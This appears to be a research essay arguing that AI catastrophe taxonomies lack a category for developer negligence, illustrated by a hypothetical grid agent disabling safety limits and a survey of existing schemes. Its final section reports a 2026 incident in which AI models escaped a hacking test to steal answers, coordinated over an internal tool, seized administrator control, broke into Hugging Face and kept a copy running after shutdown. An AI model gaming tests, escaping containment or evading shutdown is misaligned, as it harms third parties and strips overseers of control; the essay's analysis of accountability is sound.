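# Negligence as a missing category in AI catastrophe taxonomies

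## The three-way division of AI risk and the meaning of negligence

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort them into three kinds. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. Accident risk is the risk of harm from AI systems behaving in ways their makers did not intend. Structural risk arises from the incentives and environment in which companies and governments make decisions. The list does not include negligence, which in law means failing to take the care a reasonable actor would have taken against a foreseeable harm. Suppose a company skips a standard safety test before it releases an AI system, and the system fails and people die, though nobody at the company wanted that. It is unclear which of the three kinds of risk this was.

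These definitions classify a catastrophe as an accident both when the company ran every known test and when its managers released the system even though its engineers had found the fault. The law treats these two companies very differently.

### Accident, misuse and structure

The accident category came out of machine learning research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that can emerge when designers give a system the wrong objective, take too little care over how it learns or make other errors in building it. Its running example is a fictional cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The category therefore included carelessness from the start. This caused no problem for engineers, because repairing a badly written objective takes the same work whether its author was careless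 or unlucky.

Research on misuse focused more on security. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) considered only cases in which someone uses AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine the security of others. It deliberately excluded threats that arise between actors without malice, such as a "race to the bottom" on safety among competing groups.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) addresses that neglected kind of case. It argues that the accident and misuse perspectives tend to focus only on the last step in the causal chain leading to harm, when a system behaved in an unintended way or a person misused it. Policymakers then focus on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culpable individuals. Often the chain is much longer, and there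 were earlier opportunities to intervene.

They proposed adding a structural perspective, which asks how a technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives shape the technology. One of their examples is a prominent reading of the First World War, which historians still debate, in which Europe's interlocking railway schedules forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so contributed to the war's outbreak and scale. The railways worked as intended, and nobody misused them. They also compared the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which event set it off.

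The perspectives differ most clearly in what people would need to change to reduce the risk. The misuse perspective focuses on a malicious person's motives or access, and the accident perspective on making an engineer more patient, competent or cautious. In both cases, one agent could have made the harm much less likely by behaving differently. The structural perspective is for situations where changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, explains that many people might set off the avalanche, so preventing the catastrophe would mean stopping every one of them.

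That post also treats structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe applied it to the fatal Uber self-driving crash of 2018. In practice, though, the three-way division has persisted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It defines systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, a category that overlaps with structural risk but is not identical to it.

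The skipped test fits poorly under the structural heading, because one company would have prevented the disaster by running the test. Pressure from competitors may well explain why the company was in a hurry, and a structural analysis would show that, but the company was still careless. The accident heading fits better. Its usual remedy is a more cautious engineer, which implies that somebody could have taken more care, but the word "accident" doesn't indicate whether anybody should have.

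### The ladder of culpability

Lawyers sort harms by what the person responsible wanted, knew or ought to have known. Simons (2014), in *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, gives the common ranking in criminal law, from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness, negligence. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* offered AI researchers nearly the same ladder, with accident as the bottom rung. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, has precise definitions of the upper four, and the whole ladder runs like this:

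1. Intent. Causing the harm is the person's conscious object.
2. Known side effect. The person may not want the harm but is aware that it is practically certain to follow. A network operator who cuts the supply to a hospital to save a transformer, knowing that patients on ventilators will die, stands here.
3. Recklessness. The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
4. Negligence. The person is not aware of such a risk but should be.
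5. Blameless accident. Nobody intended the harm, and reasonable care would not have prevented it.

Awareness separates recklessness from negligence. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) describes the UK test for recklessness as subjective, meaning that the accused must have been aware of the risk and inadvertence no longer counts. This matters because a criminal conviction often requires at least recklessness, while negligence mostly leads to civil claims for compensation. Some American civil courts, however, also treat people as reckless if they only had reason to know of a serious danger.

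To count as reckless, the risk must also be unjustifiable. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient knowingly takes a substantial risk, but no sensible court would call that reckless.

Negligence has a criminal and a civil standard. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the failure to notice the risk has to be a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. The civil standard is easier to meet. H2O's *Breach of Duty*, a chapter in an open law casebook, quotes the rule from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American civil law, that a person is negligent if they do not exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances. The main factors are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions, which the Hand formula turns into a comparison of costs. The word "negligence" without "gross" or "criminal" in front of it normally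 has this civil meaning.

The categories of AI risk divide the commenter's ladder unevenly. Misuse covers the top rung and perhaps the one below, while accident covers the bottom three. Some of the confusion is verbal, because on the ladder an accident is a harm that nobody could have been expected to foresee, while in AI safety the word covers nearly everything unintended. Krueger (2023) objects to the division in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk).

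### One failure in three versions

A hypothetical example shows how broad the accident category is. A company builds an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own, and uses it to run a regional power network. One winter night, an unusual pattern of sensor readings leads the agent to disable the safety limits that keep power lines from carrying too much current. Equipment burns out across the region, the power stays off for days, and two hundred people die. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's research plan for severe risks, uses a similar case, an AI agent overloading a power grid, to illustrate what it calls a mistake.

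Whether two hundred deaths amount to a catastrophe depends on whose threshold one uses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves the word for risks that reach roughly 10% of the world's population. Google DeepMind's plan leaves its threshold for "severe harm" open, but rules out harms that happen regularly, such as the crash of a single self-driving car. The threshold in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, is far lower. It is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. "Catastrophe" here means harm on the Californian scale. That scale is more useful for thinking about negligence because other industries have had disasters of that size, followed by inquiries into who did what, whereas there has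 been no such inquiry into a disaster that struck a tenth of humanity.

The case has three versions, which differ in what the company did beforehand. In version A, the company ran every relevant test and took the other precautions that careful network operators take, but no test then available would have revealed the fault. In version B, a standard test that developers of such agents run on every new model would have revealed it. The company's engineers skipped the test because they assumed that the previous model's results still held, and nobody considered the matter further. In version C, the engineers ran the test, saw the agent disable the limits in a simulation and reported it. Managers released the system anyway because a repair would have taken three weeks and a large payment depended on the launch date.

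Version A is a blameless accident. CALI's *Negligence*, a casebook chapter, reprints the judgment in a similar real case. A waterworks company had prepared for the frosts that experience would lead prudent people to expect, but its precautions failed in the exceptional frost of 1855. The court found no negligence, because a reasonable man is guided by the temperatures of ordinary years.

The company in version A, however, is blameless only if a reasonable company would have put the agent in charge of the network at all. Precautions include delaying or withholding release, as well as testing. If nobody could test for a fault this dangerous, a court might think that reasonable care required a separate cut-off the agent could not touch, or a human operator with the final say. A company that knows its tests are weak has more reason to add other safeguards. The example assumes that this company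 had added them and that they failed too.

Version B is negligence. The harm was foreseeable because developers had a standard test for this fault, and the test cost very little compared with the damage from a regional blackout. The company cannot defend itself by saying it never saw the danger, because failing to see it is what it did wrong.

Small changes to the story would turn version B from negligence into recklessness, though. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which proposes formal measures of what a corporation knows, treats deploying an AI system despite clear evidence of its unreliability as recklessness, and a systemic failure to maintain reasonable care as negligence. It also treats deploying a high-stakes system with no validation procedure at all as reckless. On that view, a company that tested nothing would be reckless even without evidence of any particular fault.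 This seems right for a power network, since anyone who hands one over to a wholly untested agent presumably knows they are taking a chance. The same goes for a manager who removes a test from the schedule knowing what it is for. The company in version B is negligent rather than reckless because it tested a good deal, missed one thing and did not realise what it was risking.

Version C is recklessness because the managers knew of a substantial risk and a payment date did not justify taking it. The same release might have been defensible if the network would have collapsed within hours without the agent. The managers could not defend themselves against a charge of negligence by proving that they knew of the risk, because under the *Model Penal Code* recklessness also suffices for any offence that requires only negligence.

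*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* limits misuse to cases where a user intends to cause harm, against the developer's intent, so version C does not qualify. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote more broadly of people using AI "in an unethical manner", which could stretch to cover the managers, but the clearest cases they had in mind were malicious. Version C therefore fits most naturally under accidents, alongside the other two versions.

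### Conduct and mechanism

An engineer who examined the failed agent would find the same fault in all three versions. "AI failure" describes the mechanism by which certain sensor readings led the agent to disable the limits. "Negligence" describes conduct, which the *Model Penal Code* defines as an action or omission and its accompanying state of mind. The agent's logs will not show that developers did not run a test. To tell version A from version B, an investigator has to find out which tests existed at the time and which of them careful developers used. To tell version B from version C, the investigator needs test reports and internal messages that show who knew of the fault before the release.

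Negligence cuts across the existing categories because it can contribute to misuse as well as to accidents. If a developer carelessly ships a model with unfinished safeguards and a criminal exploits the gap, the event is classified as misuse because of the criminal's intent, and that label doesn't reflect the developer's role.

Researchers sometimes deliberately separate mechanism from conduct. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, has coders mark whether each harm first arose in the system's own outputs or behaviour, in the way people used or encountered the system, or in wider systems such as labour markets. All three versions of the blackout would get the first code. In cases of misuse, the instructions tell coders not to judge whether the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, on the ground that this is a legal question. That rule is sensible for coding so many cases,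 but foreseeability is half of what separates negligence from bad luck. Without it, a tally of incidents cannot show how many reasonable care would have prevented.

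## How AI risk taxonomies sort harm caused by carelessness

A risk taxonomy groups cases by the answer to a fixed question about each one, so two cases with the same answer end up together however much they differ in other ways. The three versions of the power-network disaster differ only in how much care the company took, so we can use them to test whether a taxonomy distinguishes levels of care at all. In version A, no available test would have found the fault; in version B, the engineers skipped the test that would have found it; and in version C, the managers knew about the fault and released the agent anyway.

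### Questions about the system

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, roughly by which actor, if any, had bad intent. Misuse and structural risks mean much the same as in the three-way division. Misalignment covers harm that the AI system knowingly causes but its developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms that the system causes without knowing it will.

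All three versions of the blackout are mistakes, assuming that the agent did not know what would follow when it disabled the safety limits. This holds whether the managers had a test report on their desks or nobody could have suspected anything, because the classification depends on what the AI system knew, not on what the engineers or managers knew. The plan has a very broad notion of knowing, which includes an "instinctive" bias learned in training. If investigators found that the agent had in some sense known about the danger, the blackout might therefore count as misalignment, but it would do so in all three versions.

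The plan has a good reason not to sort harms by fault. It groups together harms that developers can address with similar mitigations, and fault makes little difference to the choice of mitigation. The plan states explicitly that its four areas are not a categorisation, since they overlap and leave some cases out. One of its remedies for mistakes is a shield, a mechanism that verifies that an AI system's actions are safe. A working shield would have stopped the agent in all three versions. The other remedies are staged deployment, more capable AI and keeping AI away from situations with extreme stakes. An engineer can work on any of these without asking who was careless.

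Care matters more to the plan's next step, setting mistakes aside to concentrate on misuse and misalignment. The reasoning is that standard safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is no adversary. On this view, it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though partly because the bar for "severe" is so high, and it should work about as well on AI mistakes. This may be right about companies that do the testing, but the company in version B didn't test. How often AI mistakes turn into disasters therefore depends partly on how often developers neglect the standard practices, and the plan assumes without support that they mostly won't. It does call for wider agreement on safety standards, to prevent a race to the bottom.

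A coarser version of the same question arises in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the report's second edition, published in February 2026. The relevant category of its three is malfunctions, which it divides into reliability challenges and loss of control. Inside Privacy's short summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, describes malfunctions as cases where AI systems fail or operate outside their intended parameters. Every version of the blackout is a malfunction, most naturally a reliability challenge. The report covers precautions in a separate chapter on risk management, as remedies for risks of every kind.

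That arrangement suits a document meant to synthesise scientific evidence for policymakers without recommending policies. But one of its findings makes it harder to tell a blameless accident from negligence. Reliable testing before release has become more difficult because AI models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A company could run the standard test, get a clean result and still release a dangerous agent. Whether it was negligent would depend on whether careful developers already knew the test was unreliable, but the case would count as a "malfunction" either way.

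### Questions about the organisation

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, come much closer to negligence. They sort catastrophic risks by source and name four:

- malicious use;
- an AI race, in which competitive pressure drives people to deploy unsafe systems;
- organizational risks, meaning accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organisations developing them;
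- rogue AIs, which pursue goals against human interests.

Their chapter on organizational risks is full of examples of carelessness. It treats the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 as an example of "organizational negligence" and points out that the space race had largely faded by then, which means that an organization can be careless even when it is not racing a competitor. The chapter also describes an episode at OpenAI, where researchers tidying up code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward they were using to train a model. The model was supposed to learn to write helpful, uplifting text, but it spent the night producing hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped it. Whether that was negligent depends on whether developers normally check for such a mistake before they leave a training run unattended, but the episode can be classed as an organizational risk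 without settling that question.

The same chapter argues that accidents are inevitable, citing the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that they are normal in complex systems because nobody can foresee all the ways the parts interact. It also describes a flaw in KataGo, a very strong Go-playing AI, that let human amateurs beat it consistently once researchers had discovered it. Cases like this look more like version A, where even a careful developer might miss the fault.

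All three versions of the blackout belong under organizational risks: version A because the system was complex, version B because the engineers omitted a test, and version C because the managers overrode a warning. Version C might fall under the AI race instead if the managers had been hurrying to beat a competitor, but in the example they only wanted a payment.

Recklessness is harder to find in this scheme, although Hendrycks and colleagues clearly have it in mind. In their story "Weak Safety Culture", a company's chief risk officer warns that its safeguards against misuse are not robust enough for a much more capable model. The other executives overrule the warning twice, and terrorists eventually use the company's system to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The story illustrates organizational risk, though the final harm is malicious use. The malicious use category includes a research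 team that releases a model with biological research abilities because the team is excited about the benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues call this sort of recklessness potentially as dangerous as malice. The executives and the research team made similar choices but appear under different headings.

A loose category may be good enough for preventing disasters. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote for a wide audience and wanted AI companies to adopt practices such as outside teams that look for hazards, staged releases and an internal audit team that reports to the board. A company can do all of this before anything goes wrong, without anyone having to decide whether a past failure was negligent. But a good safety culture is different from adequate care, because a company with an excellent culture can still skip a vital test, and some failures at a company with a dreadful culture are ones that no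 reasonable precaution would have prevented.

Grey and Segerie instead use misuse, misalignment and systemic risks as their main categories, and discuss accidents and indifference separately, alongside race dynamics and collective action problems. This arrangement suits carelessness, which cuts across the main categories. But the blackout has no obvious place in it, because a fault triggered by odd sensor readings is neither misuse nor clearly misalignment.

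### Questions about what people expected

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, built a taxonomy around accountability. They wanted to know whose actions led to a harm, whether those people formed a unified group and whether they acted deliberately. The format comes from fault trees, the diagrams that safety engineers use to make sure they have covered every possible failure. It consists of a series of yes-or-no questions about any harm that AI causes on the scale of a society:

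1. Is a unified group, such as a company, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is type 1, diffusion of responsibility. An example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is type 2, "bigger than expected".
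3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, it is type 4, "willful indifference", where creators allow widespread harm as a side effect of a goal such as profit.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is type 5, criminal weaponization. If so, it is type 6, state weaponization.

One company created the power-network agent, and anybody who puts an AI system in charge of a region's electricity presumably expects a major impact. The third question then separates the versions. Nobody in version A or version B expected a substantial risk, so both are "worse than expected". The managers in version C had a report describing the fault and did not want anybody to die, which makes their case willful indifference. (Managers who had read the report but talked themselves into believing that the danger was tiny would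 be harder to place.)

Version B gets the same classification as version A because the questions cover only what the creators expected, not what they should have expected. The omission matters in Critch and Russell's own stories. In one, a technology company with over a billion users releases an assistant that drafts their emails and privately explains its suggestions. The assistant gets more positive feedback when it makes users nervous about the people they are writing to, so it learns to do that. Over several years, a large part of the population becomes anxious and distrustful. The creators later wish they had asked users how they were feeling about their email. Adding a survey question would have been a tiny burden compared with harm on that scale. If the harm was foreseeable, this looks like a strong case of negligence, but the taxonomy classifies it as type 3, as it would if the company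 had surveyed everybody and found nothing.

In another story, a more careful company tests its stress-advice chatbot in a six-month trial and finds that users benefit and almost never regret using it. However, the trial does not include whole groups of friends. After the release, friends who have all received the same advice encourage one another to drop out of college or leave their jobs. This harm is type 2 because the bot became far more popular than its makers expected. A court might well judge the chatbot's makers less harshly than the email company, but the two harms are of different types only because the creators expected impacts of different sizes.

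Perversely, a company that tests its system, finds a danger and carries on may be classed as willfully indifferent, while a company that never looks can truthfully say that it expected no harm. Critch and Russell recognise that creators may "look the other way". In their story for type 4, employees complain that their company has too few checks on an automated system for attracting users, but an outside audit is inconclusive because the system is too opaque to analyse. They propose making AI systems easier to interpret and holding companies to industry standards. That would help, but a company whose employees never thought to complain would probably still be classed as type 3.

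Critch and Russell note that a taxonomy can be exhaustive but useless, such as one that sorts harms by whether the day of the month was a prime number. In their view, a taxonomy is useful if it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. By that standard, grouping versions A and B is harder to excuse in their taxonomy than in Google DeepMind's plan. Preventing version A requires research into better tests or safeguards, while preventing version B requires someone to make companies run a test they already have, so an accountability taxonomy ought to separate the two. It ought to cover deployers too, but the questions about expectations concern only the creators. If the network operator had bought the agent from another company and then skipped its own checks, the operator's carelessness would not affect which type the harm falls under.

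The causal scheme of the MIT AI Risk Repository also relies on what people expected. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, gathered risks from other people's taxonomies, and by March 2026 they had 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They classify each risk by three factors:

- Entity: whether a human or an AI system made the decision or took the action that caused the risk.
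- Intent: whether the risk was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which they call intentional, or an unexpected one, which they call unintentional.
- Timing: whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each factor also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases.

Defining intent by expectation is odd, because people expect many things they don't want. A network operator might cut off a hospital to save a transformer, knowing that patients will die. The deaths are an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so on a literal reading they are intentional. Yet the examples of intentional risks in Slattery and colleagues' scheme are deliberate, such as programming an AI system to deceive. An early draft of the scheme listed side effects under "unintentional", together with mistakes, but the final definitions don't mention side effects, so the hospital deaths have no clear place.

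The results show the same uncertainty. People who build data centres know that they will use a lot of electricity, but Slattery and colleagues classify 67% of the environmental risks in their collection as unintentional and only 10% as intentional. For risks to equality and job quality, where employers may automate work precisely to save on wages, 22% are classified as unintentional and 35% as intentional. Some of this variation comes from their method. They classified each risk as its source presented it, without trying to infer intent, so the percentages reflect how people write about AI risks more than what anybody intended. They also have not yet tested whether outsiders would classify the risks in the same way.

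Recklessness is also hard to classify under this definition. The managers in version C knew a blackout could happen, but they probably hoped and even believed that it wouldn't. If "expected" means "thought likely", the blackout counts as unintentional. If it means "foresaw as a possibility", the blackout counts as intentional, and so do the crashes that every car manufacturer knows will happen.

Version B is much easier to classify. The engineers did not expect a blackout, so the blackout was unintentional, as in version A. The MIT definition depends only on what the actual engineers expected, not on what reasonable engineers would have expected. Harm from an unrecognised danger counts as unintentional, however obvious the danger should have been.

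The other two factors, who causes a risk and when, can reveal some carelessness, depending on how the risk is worded. "An agent might disable safety limits in unusual conditions" describes an unintentional risk that an AI system causes after deployment, as do about 14% of the risks in the collection. "Developers might skip a standard test" describes an unintentional risk that humans cause before deployment, as do only 3%. But a careful engineer's innocent mistake would also count as human and unintentional.

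Slattery and colleagues' second taxonomy sorts the same risks by type of harm into 24 subdomains. Carelessness has no subdomain of its own and is spread across several. "Lack of capability or robustness" covers design oversights and undetected bugs. "Competitive dynamics" covers companies that cut safety corners to stay ahead or let their products cause widespread harm for profit. "Governance failure" covers developers who release poorly designed systems because no law gives them a reason to take safety seriously.

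This project is meant to give researchers, companies and regulators a common vocabulary, and it would be unreasonable to expect it to judge fault as well. Most of its entries are general descriptions, such as "compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information", and don't involve a particular engineer whose conduct could be assessed. Slattery and colleagues would have to make up the facts to label such a risk negligent.

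### How much of negligence is missing

The table shows where each version of the blackout belongs.

| Taxonomy | Sorting question | Version A: no test would have found the fault | Version B: engineers skipped the test | Version C: managers knew of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Did the user intend the harm, or did the AI system know of it? | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
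| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Did somebody use AI to do harm, did the system fail, or did widespread deployment cause the harm? | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | What is the source of the danger? | Organizational risk | Organizational risk | Organizational risk, or AI race if a competitor caused the hurry |
| Critch and Russell | What did the creators expect and intend? | Worse than expected | Worse than expected | Willful indifference |
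| Slattery and colleagues | Who or what caused the risk, was it an expected outcome, and when did it occur? | Unintentional | Unintentional | Depends on the meaning of "expected" |

Negligence is missing from these taxonomies in the sense that none of the five schemes has a way to separate version A from version B on the ground that the company in version B should have known better, which is where civil law draws the line between bad luck and negligence. Some of the schemes do address carelessness. Hendrycks and colleagues have a category for disasters that better-run organisations would suffer less often, and Critch and Russell have one for companies that see harm coming and carry on.

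Organizational risk covers much of the conduct that makes up negligence, such as skipped precautions and ignored warnings. But it leaves out the standard of care, so the category doesn't separate accidents that a reasonable organization would have prevented from those that would have happened anyway.

Willful indifference has roughly the opposite problem. It identifies culpable companies fairly well, but only those that anticipated the harm, which makes them reckless or worse in legal terms. The category therefore leaves out ordinary negligence.

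Using the two taxonomies together would not close the gap, because they would classify both version A and version B as an organizational risk that turned out worse than expected.

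## The dispute over making negligence a separate category

AI safety researchers argued about this gap in January 2023, after their colleague David Krueger criticized the division between accident and misuse in a short post on LessWrong, a forum where many of them discuss their work. The thread, with 41 comments, contains most of the arguments for and against a separate category of negligence, although Krueger never asked for one.

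### Krueger's argument

Krueger starts by predicting that developers will deploy AI systems recklessly and negligently, without properly accounting for the harm to other people. He considers this normal for any technology that can do great harm to outsiders, unless regulation prevents it.

Krueger thinks neither "accident" nor "misuse" fits negligent conduct. "Accident" makes the harm sound unpredictable, which excuses people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did know. Good intentions are no defence, and neither is failing to predict the particular way the system would fail. "Misuse" suggests that someone used the technology to destroy the world on purpose, which almost nobody wants to do. Krueger thinks the typical culprit is somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of extinction in return for a large personal benefit.

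On the legal scale of culpability, that person is reckless, while a colleague who never thought about the risk is merely negligent. Krueger's complaint covers both, and his post includes a version of the scale.

Krueger later added that he objected mainly to treating "accident" and "misuse" as if every risk had to be one or the other. He believes that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He points out that even the doom stories of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, involve companies racing one another and teams finding reasons to cut corners. As for better terms, Krueger mostly wanted people to spell out what they meant. Another commenter, Evan Murphy, proposed replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness", and Seb Farquhar suggested that negligent catastrophes sit between accident and misuse.

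### Whether "accident" excuses anybody

Several commenters understood the word "accident" differently from Krueger. John Wentworth associated it with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", which he thought was the usual cause of industrial accidents. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and "accidentally" crashes into an IKEA.

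On the other side, Olivier Coutu reported that road safety specialists are abandoning "accident" because it suggests that nobody is to blame. Krueger replied to Byrnes that people who use "accident" often act as if it had a stricter meaning, such as an unforeseeable result.

A later text by Grey and Segerie supports his point. They define accidents as unintentional failures that happen even though developers follow "reasonable safety practices", but they also list inadequate testing among the causes. Version B of the power-network disaster, in which engineers skipped a standard test, is therefore an accident according to their list but not according to their definition. Readers could conclude both that accidents happen only to careful companies and that inadequate testing causes them.

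Both sides are probably right about some readers, and a better word would help. Krueger thought "unintentional" would be an improvement in most cases. But renaming the category would still group version B with version A, in which no test could have found the fault.

### The developer's mind and the machine's behaviour

Rob Bensinger objected to Murphy's proposal on practical grounds. He thought machine learning researchers who heard about "recklessness risk" might conclude that they bear no responsibility because they don't feel reckless at work. He also feared that people would argue about whose psychology was at fault instead of studying the AI system. He liked "accident" for its vagueness and thought its main defect was that it sounded minor, like breaking a plate. Murphy called this a fair point and suggested "catastrophic accident risk" instead.

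The worry about feelings is a good reason to avoid "recklessness", which usually requires awareness of the risk. It is a weaker reason to avoid "negligence", because a person can be negligent and feel fine, as the engineers in version B did. But Bensinger was predicting how people would react, and a legal definition won't stop them from deciding they weren't negligent because they don't feel guilty. Naming the missing precaution might work better, because an engineer can't dismiss "you did not run the test" by introspection.

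His other worry, about losing sight of the machine, looks different after a break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI said that AI models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to get the answers to the test. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain the models. OpenAI at first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, but later, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, attributed it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies" on hard tasks.

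Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, reject that starting point. They argue that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour, instead of the test environment and management's decisions, may end up building the company's defence for it. They used OpenAI's own disclosures to reconstruct what people at the company knew, and when:

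- On May 26 an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet. Nobody shut it down.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. About 1,200 agents had turned an internal software tool into a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, including credentials and methods of attack. Staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
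- On July 5 another alert revealed that agents had gained administrator-level control of that tool. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the tests on July 7.
- Between July 10 and July 13, 700 of the agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face.
- OpenAI confirmed its models' involvement on July 20 and shut down the research models on July 23. It found a last copy still running on July 29.

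Engineers need to know why the models cheated, but even a complete explanation of the cheating would not show why people restarted the test on July 7. Understanding what happened requires studying both the models and the managers.

Byrnes defended the old division for a different reason, which concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. He wanted to distinguish an AGI that kills everybody against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that kills everybody as they wanted. He complained that newcomers keep assuming he means the second, even after he has told them 25 times that he means the first. Krueger accepted that the distinction had once been useful for showing that AI can get out of control even if nobody intends harm. But he added that "a known side-effect is not an accident", and that designers' intentions are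 too incomplete to settle every case.

Byrnes then gave an example that is neither an accident nor misuse. Two countries at war each use an AGI to help them win, and each system does roughly what its generals want, but together the two systems kill everyone. He and Krueger eventually agreed that accident and misuse make a poor dichotomy for existential risk. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) asked whether the field should drop the related distinction between misuse and misalignment.

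Byrnes still wanted to use "accident" for every bad outcome of behaviour the designers never wanted, however negligent they had been. That is a reasonable way to classify what AI systems do. It doesn't show how careful the designers were, but one can assess that separately while keeping Byrnes's distinction.

### Who decides what was careless

The commenter Dagon thought the line between accidental and negligent was "always a bit political", because drawing it means assigning blame based on hypothetical worlds. Dagon warned that anyone who replaces "accident" with a harsher word will look like they are trying to blame particular organisations for the risk. Krueger replied only to a side suggestion about terminology and did not address this objection.

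The reaction to the Hugging Face break-in suggests that Dagon had a point. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, found three explanations circulating within about a week. Enthusiasts attributed the break-in to the models' brilliance. People worried about extinction did too, but found that brilliance terrifying. A third group, which included many security professionals, thought OpenAI had contained its models poorly. Klonick sided with the third group and noted that the explanation people accept affects which laws they choose. A compulsory "kill switch" is a remedy for an over-powerful machine, but a company that cuts corners needs independent audits of its testing practices.

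Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote a week after the disclosure that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists and engineers still did not know how to prevent it. The break-in resembles version A if nobody knew how to prevent it, but if developers expected it, the harm was foreseeable, and a company that can't contain its models can still choose not to run the test, or stop it. The timeline that Nguyen and colleagues later assembled favours the second reading, because it shows at least three occasions when people at OpenAI could have stopped and either did nothing or carried on.

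Politics will affect how people describe such a case, and companies have an obvious interest in the outcome. But much of the disagreement is about facts, such as who received which alert and what it would have cost to pause for a week. People can change their minds when they learn those facts, but not by arguing over the word "rogue".

### Care and incentives

Replying to Shah, Krueger admitted that the term "structural" might be bad rhetoric. But he feared that talk of carelessness would lead people to think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them towards less caution.

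This exposes a tension in his position. He blames developers who should have known better, yet he thinks most of the risk is structural, so changing one developer's behaviour would barely reduce it. The two views are compatible, because a company that skips its tests is careless even if a rival would have caused the same disaster a month later. But if there is always such a rival, making one company careful only delays the disaster by a month.

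Krueger has since leaned towards explanations based on incentives. He co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which describes an existential catastrophe in which no AI system needs to seize power. Machines become more competitive than people at almost every job, companies and governments come under pressure to use them, and those who resist lose out to those who don't. Humanity gradually loses its influence over its own institutions. It is hard to trace this outcome to a skipped test. By 2026, according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, Krueger was running Evitable, an organisation that calls the race as a whole reckless and seeks to end "the reckless race to develop superintelligence", with governments doing most of the enforcing.

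People divide in a similar way over the Hugging Face case. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the NYU professor Justin Cappos explains that competition gives companies little reason to adopt safety controls unilaterally. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, calls OpenAI's experiments reckless and negligent, and says the harm was entirely avoidable. He blames the company's belief in its mission more than commercial pressure, but he doesn't expect the company to reform itself and wants outside intervention. So a person can call a company careless without believing that urging it to be more careful will solve the problem.

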